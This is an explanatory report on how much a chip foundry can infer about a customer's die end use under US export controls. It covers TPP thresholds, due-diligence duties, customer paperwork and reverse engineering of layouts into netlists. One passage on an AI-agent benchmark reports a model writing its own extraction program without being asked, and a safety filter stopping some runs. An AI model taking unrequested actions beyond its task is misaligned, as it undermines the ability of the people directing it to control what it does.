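# What a chip foundry can infer about the end use of a customer's die

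## What a foundry does, and what "end use" means

A semiconductor foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The largest, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes processors for Apple, Nvidia, AMD and hundreds of other customers. Customers do not always tell the foundry what a chip is for, and some have a reason to lie. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 it has expected foundries to notice when a customer orders such a chip under another description. How well a foundry can do that depends on what it can infer from the information it has: the design file, the size of the silicon die, packaging instructions, purchase orders, and the customer's name and owners.

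### The division of labour

The designer decides what a circuit will do, works out its logic and converts the result into a layout file, which describes every layer of the chip as geometric shapes. Few designers own a factory, whether they are large companies like Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm or start-ups with a few dozen employees. The foundry makes a set of masks from the shapes and uses them to print the circuit, layer by layer, onto a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Each wafer carries many copies of the same circuit, and a saw cuts it into separate pieces called dies.

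An outsourced assembly and test company, or OSAT, usually takes over from there. It mounts the die on a base that supplies power and carries signals, encloses the die and tests the finished part. Some foundries do this work themselves for their most demanding products. The part then goes to a company that builds it into servers, phones or cars, and the final buyer of those products has usually never dealt with the foundry.

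People use "chip" for both the bare die and the packaged part, but US export regulations use narrower terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, defines a circuit on a single piece of silicon as a monolithic integrated circuit, and two or more of these on a common base as a multichip integrated circuit. The distinction matters because a foundry that makes one die of a multichip product may never see the others.

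A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as "16 nanometre" or "5 nanometre". These names once corresponded to a dimension of the transistor and are now mostly labels, but a smaller number still means more transistors fit into each square millimetre. A customer cannot deceive the foundry about the node, because the foundry runs the process. For this reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security preferred the node to customers' statements in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for foundries and OSATs.

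An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for one kind of arithmetic. A neural network stores what it has learned as large tables of numbers, and running it means multiplying those tables by others. Each step, called a multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. An accelerator has thousands of small units that do this in parallel, and they stand idle unless data arrives fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) keeps them supplied from stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor in the same package. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines HBM by its speed, not by any industry standard. The February 2025 correction to its foundry rule counts memory as HBM if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre that the package or stack occupies.

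Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, is an example of how the work is divided among companies. Nvidia designs it. TSMC makes the die and assembles the package, using HBM from memory makers such as SK Hynix. Server manufacturers build the part into machines and sell them to data-centre operators, many of whom rent them out by the hour. A customer who rents one is four contracts away from the foundry.

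### Four questions in one phrase

"End use" runs together four questions, and the evidence for each lies in a different place:

1. What does the circuit do? It might be an accelerator, a network switch or a phone processor.
2. How fast does it do it?
3. Who will receive it?
4. What will that party do with it?

A foundry has at least some physical evidence of a die's function and performance, because both are properties of the die itself. The evidence about who receives it is commercial, such as orders, shipping addresses and ownership records. Its use depends on what someone does with it later, and even the buyer may not have decided that when the die is made.

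A hospital and an army could install the same accelerator in their servers, the hospital to detect tumours in scans and the army to detect vehicles in aerial photographs. Both servers may run the same type of neural network, and the circuits on the die perform the same multiply-accumulates. The networks differ in their weights, which are set by training on different images and loaded as software long after the wafer has left the foundry. Inspecting the silicon could not distinguish the two uses, because the dies are identical.

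For some circuits, the function nearly determines the use. A die that can compute only the hash function used in Bitcoin mining will almost certainly mine Bitcoin. Accelerators are near the other extreme, since their function is compatible with many uses.

US law now contains a real version of the hospital example. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to display. Whether the same accelerator in the same building needs a licence can therefore depend on the program it runs.

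### Why governments put the question to foundries

In the foundry rule, BIS justified the controls on the grounds that large AI models could help China's armed forces design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and speed up military planning and logistics. Such models need many advanced chips, which are extremely hard to make without US technology, software and tools. This dependence also lets the controls apply abroad, because they cover chips that are the "direct product" of certain US technology or that come from a plant that is itself such a product. A Taiwanese foundry can therefore need a US licence to fill a Singaporean company's order.

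Foundries are also a practical place to put a check, because an evader cannot easily replace them. Very few companies can manufacture at the most advanced nodes, whereas almost anyone can register a company and place an order. BIS reported persistent attempts to get round the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. In the best-known case, dies from TSMC reached the Chinese company Huawei, which US rules barred from receiving them. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, written by former TSMC lawyer Fang-Wei Lin and Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes that the heaviest burden falls on the foundries, which must collect, check and report information about designers. But foundries are not necessarily well informed about where chips go, since, as Lin and Harithas observed, exporters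 generally cannot see whether a customer passes them on.

### Performance as a number

Of the four questions, performance is the one that BIS has reduced to a formula. Its measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so in practice one can multiply the datasheet's figure in trillions of operations per second by the bit length. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. Including it puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. In BIS's example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

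Three further conventions prevent obvious disputes over a chip's TPP. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. If it has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of theirs. If it can skip zeros in its data, the maker may advertise the higher speed this allows, but only the speed without skipping counts.

The second measure relates this figure to the amount of silicon:

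Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which rise from the surface as fins or stacked sheets. Advanced nodes use these instead of the flat transistors found in older nodes.

Both measures feed into 3A090, the entry for advanced computing chips on the US list of controlled goods. A chip falls under its stricter paragraph, 3A090.a, if it meets either of two conditions:

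- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more

A lower tier, 3A090.b, applies to some chips with less performance or less density. BIS introduced the two-paragraph structure in October 2023, replacing a more complicated text, through the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS had learned that chips not covered by the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as those that were. The thresholds still stand. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists no changes to them among those that took effect on 19 November 2026. The licence destinations did change. The worldwide requirement of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, is gone, and Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have joined China and other restricted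 destinations.

The H100 has a die area of 814 mm² and performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without skipping zeros. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and its performance density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19. Each figure is more than three times its threshold.

The density condition matters for smaller chips. If a designer cut the H100 into four equal parts and sold each as a separate product, each would have a TPP of roughly 3,960, below 4,800, but the density would still be about 19, so 3A090.a would still cover all four. To avoid the control by splitting the chip, the designer would need about ten parts, each with a TPP just under 1,600. A single chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need more than 811 mm² of silicon to avoid the control, which is roughly the area of the whole H100 for less than a third of its performance.

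A foundry knows the die area in the density formula to a fraction of a square millimetre, but it relies on the designer for the TPP. The rule uses the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, and a dishonest customer will supply a document with false figures.

3A090 depends on a chip's intended market as well as its speed. It does not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 that was neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Two products built around the same die can therefore be classified differently if one is sold for servers and the other for gaming computers. The intended market may be stated in a sales presentation that the foundry never sees.

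The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assesses a finished chip's performance separately from its recipient and use. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule, lets companies apply to sell China certain chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. An independent US laboratory must first test samples from every shipment to confirm their performance. For the recipient and use, BIS relies on paperwork in which the applicant certifies that the sale breaks no restriction on military or other barred uses, lists certain remote users, and describes how the buyer will screen its own customers. The November rule on data centres also treats the two separately. Its threshold is exactly 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, but whether the licence requirement applies depends on what the supplier knows about the data centre's clients.

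### What counts as knowing

"Knowledge" has a wider meaning in US export law than in ordinary speech. It includes certainty about a fact, but also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", according to the definition reproduced by the law blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement. "Reason to know" and "reason to believe" are variants of the same term. Authorities can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts, or from willful avoidance of them. The export regulations have used the high-probability standard since 1996. US anti-bribery law adopted it in 1988 and applies it to companies that pay bribes through agents, an arrangement that resembles selling chips through an intermediary.

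*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the working rules for a foundry. If nothing about an order looks abnormal, and no specific regulation requires more, the seller may rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate. For advanced chips, special rules for foundries have required more since 2025. If there is a "red flag", the seller must inquire and then weigh all the information again. BIS's examples include a customer with little or no business background, a buyer who will not discuss end use, and a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. If the suspicion has an innocent explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should either withdraw or put the facts to BIS, because going ahead risks a finding that it had knowledge all along.

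Two parts of this guidance are especially important for foundries. First, one employee's knowledge can count as the whole firm's, so if an engineer recognises an accelerator in a customer's layout, the firm may be treated as knowing about it even if the compliance office never hears of it. Second, a firm must not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would reach it in the normal course of business.

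That second duty is hard to reconcile with the way foundries work. BIS acknowledged that contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file. Such a clause protects the designer's trade secrets, but it also keeps the foundry from learning things it might have to act on. On a narrow reading, the guidance protects the foundry, because studying what a circuit does was never part of its normal business and so it has not cut off any information. That argument is weaker once a red flag appears, because the foundry then has a duty to inquire, and the guidance contains no exception for contracts that prevent it from doing so.

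## What the customer hands over, from first contact to finished wafers

A foundry learns about a new chip in stages, over months. Europractice, a European service through which universities and companies buy manufacturing from TSMC, lists the dates for small orders in its *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2025). The schedule covers shared wafers, on which several customers split the cost of making prototypes. For the April 2026 run at 7 nanometres, a customer had to reserve a place by 23 December, sign a quote or purchase order by 6 February, submit a trial layout by 11 March and send the final layout by 5 April. Tape-out was on 7 April, with dies due to ship on 6 August.

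On that schedule, TSMC had a trial version of the layout for almost four weeks before tape-out and kept the wafers for another four months. A foundry would therefore have time to study a design before shipping any wafers, if it wanted to.

### Registration, design kits and licensed blocks

At first contact, the customer hands over mostly commercial data: its name, address and contacts, and its own statements about the product. These statements can be detailed. Georgia Tech's *Export Questionnaire for Chip Fabrication*, a university form from September 2024 with some wording specific to the foundry GlobalFoundries, requires researchers to describe the product and its final end use ("baseband for mobile phone" is one model answer). They must also answer questions about military applications, end users in China, Russia and several other countries, and any involvement of Huawei.

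The form requires much more technical evidence for some products than for others. For certain radio amplifiers, the researcher must attach a graph of output power against frequency. For advanced computing chips, the researcher answers one yes-or-no question about whether the chip both meets the parameters of 3A090 and has one of several links to China. An honest "no" therefore does not rule out that the chip is an AI accelerator.

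The customer also chooses a process and obtains its design kit, a set of files that describe the foundry's transistors and the rules for drawing them. Michigan State University, which uses kits from TSMC, Samsung, Intel and others, typically receives them under a nondisclosure agreement or a purchase order. According to its annual report, TSMC had provided about 4,000 kits by 2025, for uses including digital logic, radio circuits, image sensors and high-voltage drivers. The foundry can rule out some products from the choice of kit, since nobody builds an AI accelerator with an image-sensor kit. But a kit for digital logic at an advanced node would suit a phone processor, a network switch or an accelerator.

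Few designers draw every part of a chip themselves. TSMC and its partners offer about 93,000 cell libraries and reusable circuit blocks, including memories and interfaces. *Fab Forensics* (Bloom, Narahari and Simha) describes two forms in which vendors sell such blocks. Soft blocks are source code or logic that the designer's software blends into the rest of the circuit, so the foundry receives no separate file for them. Hard blocks are finished layout drawn for one foundry's process, and someone must merge them into the customer's file.

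The foundry sometimes merges third-party blocks into the design itself. For designs with a resistive-memory block, Europractice's guidelines have the vendor send third-party blocks to TSMC's own merge team, so TSMC knows what the block is without having to recognise it from its shapes. The block's presence is better evidence of end use than the customer's description of the product, because a customer can easily misdescribe a chip but has to pay to license a block and give up die area to include it.

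### Tape-out forms, the layout file and masks

At tape-out the customer fills in forms and uploads the layout. *System and method for customized tape-out requests for integrated circuit manufacturing* (Tsao, Feng and Tseng, 2005), a TSMC patent application, describes an online version of this step. The customer enters a company name, an order number and the manufacturing process, then specifies the metal layers and answers technical questions, such as whether the design needs a certain type of capacitor or an extra implant to protect against static electricity. Software uses the answers to work out which masks the design requires and looks for inconsistencies.

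The sample questions all concern manufacture rather than the chip's purpose. The system was designed partly to let customers complete a request with little or no help from the foundry's engineers, which saves time but also removes an occasion on which an engineer might ask what the chip is for. The application is two decades old and today's forms will differ, but TSMC has continued to automate. In 2020, it upgraded a system through which customers issue their own instructions for wafers in production, with a complete log of each one.

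A design's name may reveal nothing about its end use. Georgia Tech's *Export Control eRouting Module Submission and Review Procedures For Chip Fabrication* gives the sample name MPW4R05_Burdell_2D_Blue_062920. The foundry supplies the first part, which identifies the production run. The rest is the researcher's surname, the number of designs (two), an arbitrary word and the expected tape-out date. One place on a shared wafer can hold several designs, so an order may cover more than one chip.

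The layout file is by far the most informative item the foundry receives. As Bloom and colleagues point out, it in effect contains the whole design, though working out a chip's function from the polygons takes considerable work. The foundry also edits the file, adding, removing and reshaping polygons to suit its equipment. For example, it widens lines that would otherwise be too fine to print.

Mask-preparation staff also compare successive versions of a layout. *Layout Database File Control* (Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault, 2018) explains that a designer who finds a fault usually changes only a few wiring layers, which saves the cost of new masks for the rest and lets the foundry use wafers it has already partly processed. The staff must confirm that the lower layers are identical and that only the expected ones have changed. They therefore know where a revision differs from the original,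 but not what the change is meant to achieve.

### Wafer tests and production orders

Finished wafers go through two kinds of tests. In wafer acceptance tests, the foundry measures small test structures printed alongside the dies to confirm that the process worked. In wafer sort, also called chip probing, a machine touches needles to each die and checks whether the circuit works. USJC, a Japanese foundry, provides both sets of results through its customer portal.

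Acceptance data describe the manufacturing process, so they would look much the same for a phone processor and an accelerator made on the same production line. Wafer sort can reveal more because it needs a test program with input signals, expected outputs, voltages and clock rates. But many of these programs only check that the gates respond correctly, and never run the chip as its user would.

The foundry may not test whether the dies work. The Trusted Access Program Office, a US defence office, used to buy manufacturing from GlobalFoundries for its clients. According to its page *Dedicated Production Runs*, archived in 2016, the office usually quoted prices for untested production wafers and gave prices for tested ones on request. If a customer takes untested wafers, the foundry has no functional test results unless the customer shares them.

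Production orders add quantities and dates. The office's clients had to confirm that their prototypes worked before placing a first production order, after which they could buy as many wafers as they liked. Prototype batches are much smaller. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), a US trade body, put a shared-wafer batch at a few hundred dies per design, argued that such batches could not support AI applications, and asked BIS to exempt them from the foundry rule. The argument is reasonable for the prototypes themselves, but an exemption would remove an early opportunity to check a chip that the customer may later order in bulk, because the foundry first receives the layout at the prototype stage.

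The foundry closely tracks the wafers in its possession. TSMC gives customers data, updated three times a day, on each lot's progress through fabrication, assembly, final testing and shipping.

### Packaging and shipping instructions

If the foundry packages the chip, it needs the package design, so it knows how many dies go into the product and what memory sits beside them. BIS's 2025 foundry rule treats this knowledge as reliable enough to establish whether the finished part exceeds the rule's transistor limit.

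If another company does the packaging, the foundry may receive little more than a delivery address and instructions for preparing the wafers, such as how thin to grind them, whether to add solder bumps and whether to saw them into dies. The foundry then does not know what else will go into the package with its die. This concerned BIS because a customer could order a die just below a limit and have the packaging company build it into a more powerful product.

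The OSAT also has incomplete information. For some designers, the 2025 rule required an OSAT to attest to the transistor count of the final package before the foundry could ship to it. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the OSAT would have only a planned package design at that stage, and could not give an accurate count without technical details from the foundry. It added that a company that only tests chips cannot validate the count. A reliable count requires the foundry's data on the die and the packager's data on the rest of the package. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS has since narrowed the ways foundries and OSATs can clear chips from designers who lack approved or authorised status.

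The foundry's records mostly end after shipment. In its annual report for 2024, quoted by the Taipei Times (2025), TSMC says its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into how final products are used and by whom. TSMC had an interest in stressing this, because its silicon had recently turned up at Huawei. The claim is still plausible, since no later step requires anyone to report back to the foundry.

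### What the foundry does not normally receive

A foundry can make a working chip without knowing what it is for, and the designer usually keeps several documents that would explain its purpose. The table lists the main ones, with a judgement of whether a foundry could demand each one and check its contents.

| Item | Could a foundry demand it? | Could it check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Source description of the logic | Yes, against strong resistance | Yes, but only by converting it to a netlist and comparing that with the layout |
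| Product specification | Yes, easily | In part, against die area, licensed blocks and packaging |
| Intended clock speed | Yes | In part, by testing finished dies |
| Firmware and software | Only what exists at tape-out | No, because the customer can replace it later |
| Final buyer's name | Yes, if the designer knows it | Only through commercial records |

Foundries at advanced nodes can ask for more information because their customers have few alternatives. Regulators can also require them to ask. Under the 2025 rule, foundries had to collect a vetting form from certain designers who were not yet on BIS's approved list, and report each quarter the product names, model numbers where known, and quantities of those designers' controlled chips.

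These statements still come from the customer and can be false. Peak performance is proportional to clock speed, so declaring 500 megahertz for an accelerator that will run at 1 gigahertz halves its apparent TPP. The layout file has no field that would reveal the false figure.

A netlist would be easier to verify. Foundries already give customers rule files for a "layout versus schematic" check, in which software confirms that the drawn shapes form the intended circuit. A foundry that demanded the netlist could run this check itself and catch a netlist for some other circuit. Its engineers could then start from a list of gates and connections instead of polygons. The customer could still remove every meaningful label, so the netlist would show how the gates are connected without explaining what the circuit does.

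### Companies between the designer and the foundry

Many designers don't deal with the foundry directly. TSMC's 2025 annual report lists 29 design-centre partners and eight "value chain aggregators", firms that typically take a customer's chip from design through manufacture, packaging and test. Presto Engineering's *Foundry tape-out services* advertises foundry access and tape-out submission, and identifies the firm as a channel partner of GlobalFoundries. Some intermediaries also place the order. The Trusted Access Program Office's *Dedicated Prototype Runs* describes how the office contracted with GlobalFoundries to make the masks and wafers for a client's design.

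An intermediary's knowledge of a chip depends on when it joins the work. A designer's source description becomes a netlist, and software then places and connects the gates to produce the layout. A company hired for this last step needs the netlist and timing targets, including the clock speed. A company hired earlier will also have the source description and probably the product specification. If it also arranges packaging, it knows which other dies and memories go into the product. A design-service company with no factory can therefore know much more about a chip's function than the foundry that makes it.

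A foundry could ask the intermediary for a description of the chip and compare it with the designer's. The intermediary is not neutral, though, since the designer pays it and may have bound it to secrecy. An intermediary can also hide the designer. If it is the customer of record, the foundry's registration data describe the intermediary, and the designer appears only if someone names it. This complicates the ownership checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security has required of foreign foundries since November 2026.

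### What staff may inspect, and what they look at

Contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse design files, and internal rules also restrict what its staff can inspect. Under TSMC's policy, only authorised personnel can see a particular customer's engineering and production data. Such restrictions can separate evidence that would be more informative together. For example, a compliance officer who has the ownership records may have no access to the layout, and the mask engineer who works on the layout may know nothing about the owner.

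Designers have good reasons to want these limits. Bloom and colleagues note that a single rogue employee could copy the layout file, sell it or tamper with it, and that several working together could make extra chips to sell. A foundry also serves its customers' direct competitors. Inspection for export control would add to the risk by producing a written account of how the chip works, which a rival could use far more easily than the polygons in the layout file.

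Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault note that companies commonly avoid sending partners unnecessary data. They suggest calculating a separate signature for each layer and each small window of a layout, so that two parties could confirm their layouts match by comparing signatures instead of exchanging the layouts. Bloom and colleagues propose secure hardware that records who edited a file, where, when and how, and sends the record to the designer. They intended it to expose tampering, but a similar log could show a designer which analyses a foundry had run, though it would not stop the results from leaking.

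In ordinary production, foundries look for manufacturing problems. Software checks the widths and spacings of shapes, inspection machines search masks for defects, and engineers study yields. The foundry's computers process every shape in the customer's design, but none of this work requires anyone to know what the circuit computes.

Foundry staff can also learn about products from conversation. TSMC holds quarterly business and technical reviews with customers, and two customers provided 36% of its revenue in 2025. Its engineers very likely know what those two companies' chips do. A new customer that orders through an intermediary and fills in automated forms may never have such a conversation. BIS singled out newer customers in 2025 as a possible heightened risk of diversion.

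## Reading a chip's function from its layout file

To learn what a customer's chip does, a foundry would have to work backwards through the design process. The designer turns a source description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, which loses the names, the hierarchy and the grouping of single bits into numbers. The designer then turns the netlist into a layout, which replaces the list of connections with geometry. To reverse this, software finds transistors among the shapes, groups them into gates, rebuilds the netlist, and searches it for larger blocks such as adders or processors. Software can recover the netlist almost perfectly. Finding the larger blocks is much harder, but a foundry that only wants to spot AI accelerators can skip most of that work.

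### From shapes to gates

A layout file groups its shapes by layer. One layer holds areas of active silicon, another holds the strips that switch transistors on and off, and most of the rest hold metal wires and the vertical connections between them. A strip forms a transistor wherever it crosses active silicon. Software can find every crossing and trace the metal to determine how the transistors are connected.

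The "layout versus schematic" check that designers run before tape-out extracts the transistors and their connections from the layout, then compares them with the designer's netlist. In 2020, Rajarathnam, Lin and colleagues used this check in *ReGDS* to find out how much an insider at a foundry could recover. An insider would not have the designer's netlist, so the researchers supplied a dummy netlist containing one inverter, the simplest logic gate. The comparison failed, but the software still wrote out every transistor in the layout and all the connections.

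The next step relies on standard cells, the ready-drawn gates and storage elements from which designers assemble most digital logic. A two-input NAND gate, for example, has four transistors in a characteristic arrangement that software can search for. However, the two ends of a transistor are interchangeable in the drawing, so extraction can produce several versions of the same gate. ReGDS avoids this problem by scoring each connection between two transistors without regard to which end is which. A connection between two ends scores 8, one between two control terminals scores 32, and one between an end and a control terminal scores 2. If both transistors also connect to a supply line, the score rises by 1. In the NAND gate, two of the transistors share both ends and the supply, so their score is 8 + 8 + 1 = 17 in every version.

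Rajarathnam and colleagues tried this on 38 circuits laid out with a commercial TSMC library for the 40-nanometre node, ranging from 478 transistors to 7.37 million in a processor. The program assigned every transistor in every circuit to a gate. Matching the processor's transistors took about 16 minutes on a four-core desktop computer. The recovered netlists differed from the originals in some gates (one circuit went from 84 gates to 91, because the program records an AND gate as a NAND gate and an inverter), but a formal check confirmed that they computed the same functions. For the four circuits with the most flip-flops, which each store one bit, the researchers could only run that check piece by piece.

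### The foundry's head start

An outside analyst has to begin with a packaged chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes how the analyst dissolves the package in acid, strips the die layer by layer, and photographs each layer in overlapping tiles with an electron microscope. The analyst then uses software to stitch the tiles together and try to distinguish wires from background. A speck of dust or an uneven etch can break a connection, so a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip. The equipment costs millions of dollars. Most published work covers nodes from 180 to 28 nanometres. Only four papers deal with fin-shaped transistors, and none deals with the stacked-sheet transistors that have begun to replace them.

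A foundry needs none of this, because the customer has sent it the coordinates of every shape. This also helps at the later stages. Karadağ and colleagues criticise netlist research for assuming an error-free netlist, which is unrealistic for anyone working from photographs but realistic for a foundry. Published accuracy figures may therefore apply better to foundries than to the outside analysts researchers often have in mind.

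The foundry often has the cell library too, since it or one of its partners supplied it. Rajarathnam and colleagues warn that extraction becomes very challenging without the library, but they count the definitions of layers and devices as part of it, and a foundry always has those because they describe its own process. If a designer draws its own cells, the foundry loses only the ready-made patterns to search for. It can still extract the transistors and use them to work out what each unfamiliar cell does, once per cell type.

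The work no longer requires a specialist program. In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents small circuits to analyse, including a data switch with 2,072 cells whose layout they had stripped of internal names. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, tasked with exposing eight planted faults, wrote its own extraction program without being asked. It succeeded in two of four valid runs from the layout, compared with three of five from the netlist. Starting from the layout raised the median time from 25 minutes to 37. There were too few runs to compare success rates, but the extra time was modest.

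A foundry might still struggle to use such a model. The provider's safety filter stopped 7 of the 44 runs on this circuit, and customers would probably object to their layouts leaving the foundry.

### From gates to blocks

Karadağ and colleagues divide the rest of the work into four steps. The analyst splits the netlist into groups of gates, identifies what each group does, recovers the algorithm that the groups carry out together, and interprets that algorithm in context. Most research deals with the first two steps. Experts still do the last step by hand, and the review found no method that automates all four.

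Arithmetic circuits are the easiest to find. In *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering*, Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021) explain that circuits operating on whole numbers have repeating patterns and perform a fairly limited set of functions. They caution that a method can score well by identifying only these circuits while missing the small, irregular control circuits that probably contain more information about the chip. This is a serious objection if the goal is to understand a whole design, but it matters less to a foundry looking for accelerators, because an accelerator is distinguished by its arithmetic.

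Splitting the netlist includes working out which flip-flops belong to the same register, meaning which bits form one number. This helps with export control because the width of the numbers entering a multiplier is the bit length in the TPP formula. In *LADA*, Xu and Pagliarini (2026) improved on an established method by adding each flip-flop's position on the die, which a foundry knows exactly. Position helps because design software tends to place the bits of a register close together.

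On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping, the average score for nine designs rose from 0.86 to 0.95. For 60 other designs, which the researchers had not used to tune the method, it rose only from 0.87 to 0.90. Both methods averaged only 0.52 to 0.65 on versions without clock gating, a power-saving technique that switches off idle registers and so reveals which flip-flops work together. Clock gating is common in commercial chips, so the higher scores are more relevant.

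Researchers have mostly used graph neural networks to identify what a group of gates does. These models treat each gate as a point in a graph and learn to label it from its own features and those of its neighbours. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022) reports that one such model, GNN-RE, assigned more than 80% of gates to the right type of block in circuits containing multipliers, adders and control logic.

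Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong Code, Right Structure*, retrained GNN-RE with circuits written by language models. On a benchmark of 37 small arithmetic netlists, the network reached 97.1% accuracy with the original training data and 98.2% with the best set of generated circuits. When the researchers replaced the test circuits with other implementations of the same adders and multipliers, accuracy with the original training data fell to 92.8%. The network had partly learned to recognize particular multiplier designs rather than multipliers in general.

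In a harder test that was closer to a foundry's situation, Cai and colleagues trained the network on variants of the blocks in one small processor system, then used it to label the gates of a system it had never seen. At best, it labelled 84% of gates correctly. The score was only 55% when every type of block counted equally, whatever its size, so the network did well on large blocks and poorly on small ones. The 84% figure is more relevant to a foundry looking for arrays of multipliers that fill much of a die. But neither system contained an AI accelerator, and the researchers kept module boundaries intact during the first stage of synthesis, whereas a commercial design flow may merge logic across them.

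Language models can go further and rewrite gates as readable code. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) names foundries among the parties that could do this. Its method cuts the netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next value of a group of related registers. One agent rewrites each piece, and a separate program either proves the new version equivalent or returns an example where the two differ. A recovery counted as successful if the final code was provably equivalent to the netlist and had lost more than 60% of its gate-level operators. The method succeeded for 17 of 21 combinations of model and circuit, compared with 6 when the model received the whole netlist at once. With a cheap model, the median cost was below one dollar.

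One of the test circuits was a pipelined multiply-accumulate unit of 570 gates, which is directly relevant to accelerators. An earlier version of the method was run on it once and recovered it, leaving no gate-level operators in the code.

In *RTLREX*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) exactly recovered all 30 circuits from a 2022 design contest. Those circuits store nothing between clock cycles, so they can include multipliers but not complete processors. Their system also identified another circuit, from its full table of 65,536 inputs and outputs, as an exponential function in bfloat16, a number format developed for AI. The format itself suggests that a chip is meant for AI, because few other products need it.

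Zhou and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only the layout file of a circuit of about 1,900 gates, drawn for an academic 7-nanometre process. The circuit computes softmax, an operation language models use to weigh one word against others. In under ten minutes, Claude produced code that matched the original in more than 250,000 simulated cycles. The researchers point out that the match alone proves little about understanding, because a plain copy of the netlist would match too. Claude also identified the circuit's parts, including the exponential, the final normalisation and the logic that masks some of the inputs, which is more useful to a foundry. A foundry that found such a unit in a customer's die would have good evidence that the customer designed the die for neural networks.

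### From test circuits to a full-size die

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, nearly 11,000 times as many as the largest circuit in the ReGDS experiments. Rajarathnam and colleagues found that matching time grew roughly in proportion to the number of transistors. At that rate, their desktop computer would need about 117 days to process the H100, and 1,000 such computers would need about three hours. The estimate is crude because the time also depends on how the layout divides into pieces. For example, two circuits of about 1.66 million transistors each took 154 and 470 seconds. Still, a foundry could afford the computation, and designers already extract the transistors of complete dies this large when they check their own layouts, so a foundry could almost certainly obtain a full netlist.

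Understanding the whole chip is harder. If half of the H100's transistors formed logic, with four to a gate, the die would have 10 billion gates. The largest circuit that Efe and colleagues recovered had 20,794, and they used an earlier version of their method, which succeeded in one of two runs. The final version reached 4,909 gates, in one of four runs. At the larger circuit's cost per gate, the model's fees for an H100 would be roughly $12 million. The larger problem is that the proofs that cover a whole design become harder as it grows.

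Other methods handle larger netlists by trying to recover less information. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) describes a neural network that looks only for the registers that hold a circuit's control state, and reports that it can process netlists of millions of gates. This would help an analyst find the control logic, but not work out what it controls.

The research is also weaker than the number of papers suggests. Karadağ and colleagues tested all 30 sets of published code and data in their collection and could reproduce the key results of only seven papers. A foundry would have to repeat the experiments on its customers' designs before trusting any of the accuracy figures.

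Repetition makes the problem manageable. The H100's full die has 144 copies of one processor block, and each contains several copies of a smaller unit for matrix arithmetic. A foundry can interpret one unit and count the copies instead of interpreting 10 billion gates. The published methods can already handle multiply-accumulate circuits.

### Signs in the floor plan

The arrangement of large blocks on the die, called the floor plan, shows where to look. Memory is the easiest part to measure, because it consists of a tiny cell repeated millions of times, and the foundry usually designed that cell. Software can search for the cell and add up the area. Repeated logic is often easy to find too, because a layout file can store a block once with a list of its positions. A program can then rank the blocks by how often they occur and how much area they cover. If the designer's software placed each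 copy separately, the shapes will differ, and the foundry has to compare the copies as netlists.

One would expect an accelerator to have large grids of identical arithmetic units, with memory next to them and relatively little control logic. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, from 2015, fits this description. According to Google's account of the chip, the grid of 65,536 multipliers filled about a quarter of the die, the main memory buffer nearly 30%, and control about 2%. But the proportions vary with the design. Some accelerators keep most of a model's data on the die and need far more memory there, while others fetch the data from HBM and use the area for arithmetic. Identifying accelerators by a fixed limit on the share of memory would therefore miss one type or the other.

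### Tags in licensed blocks

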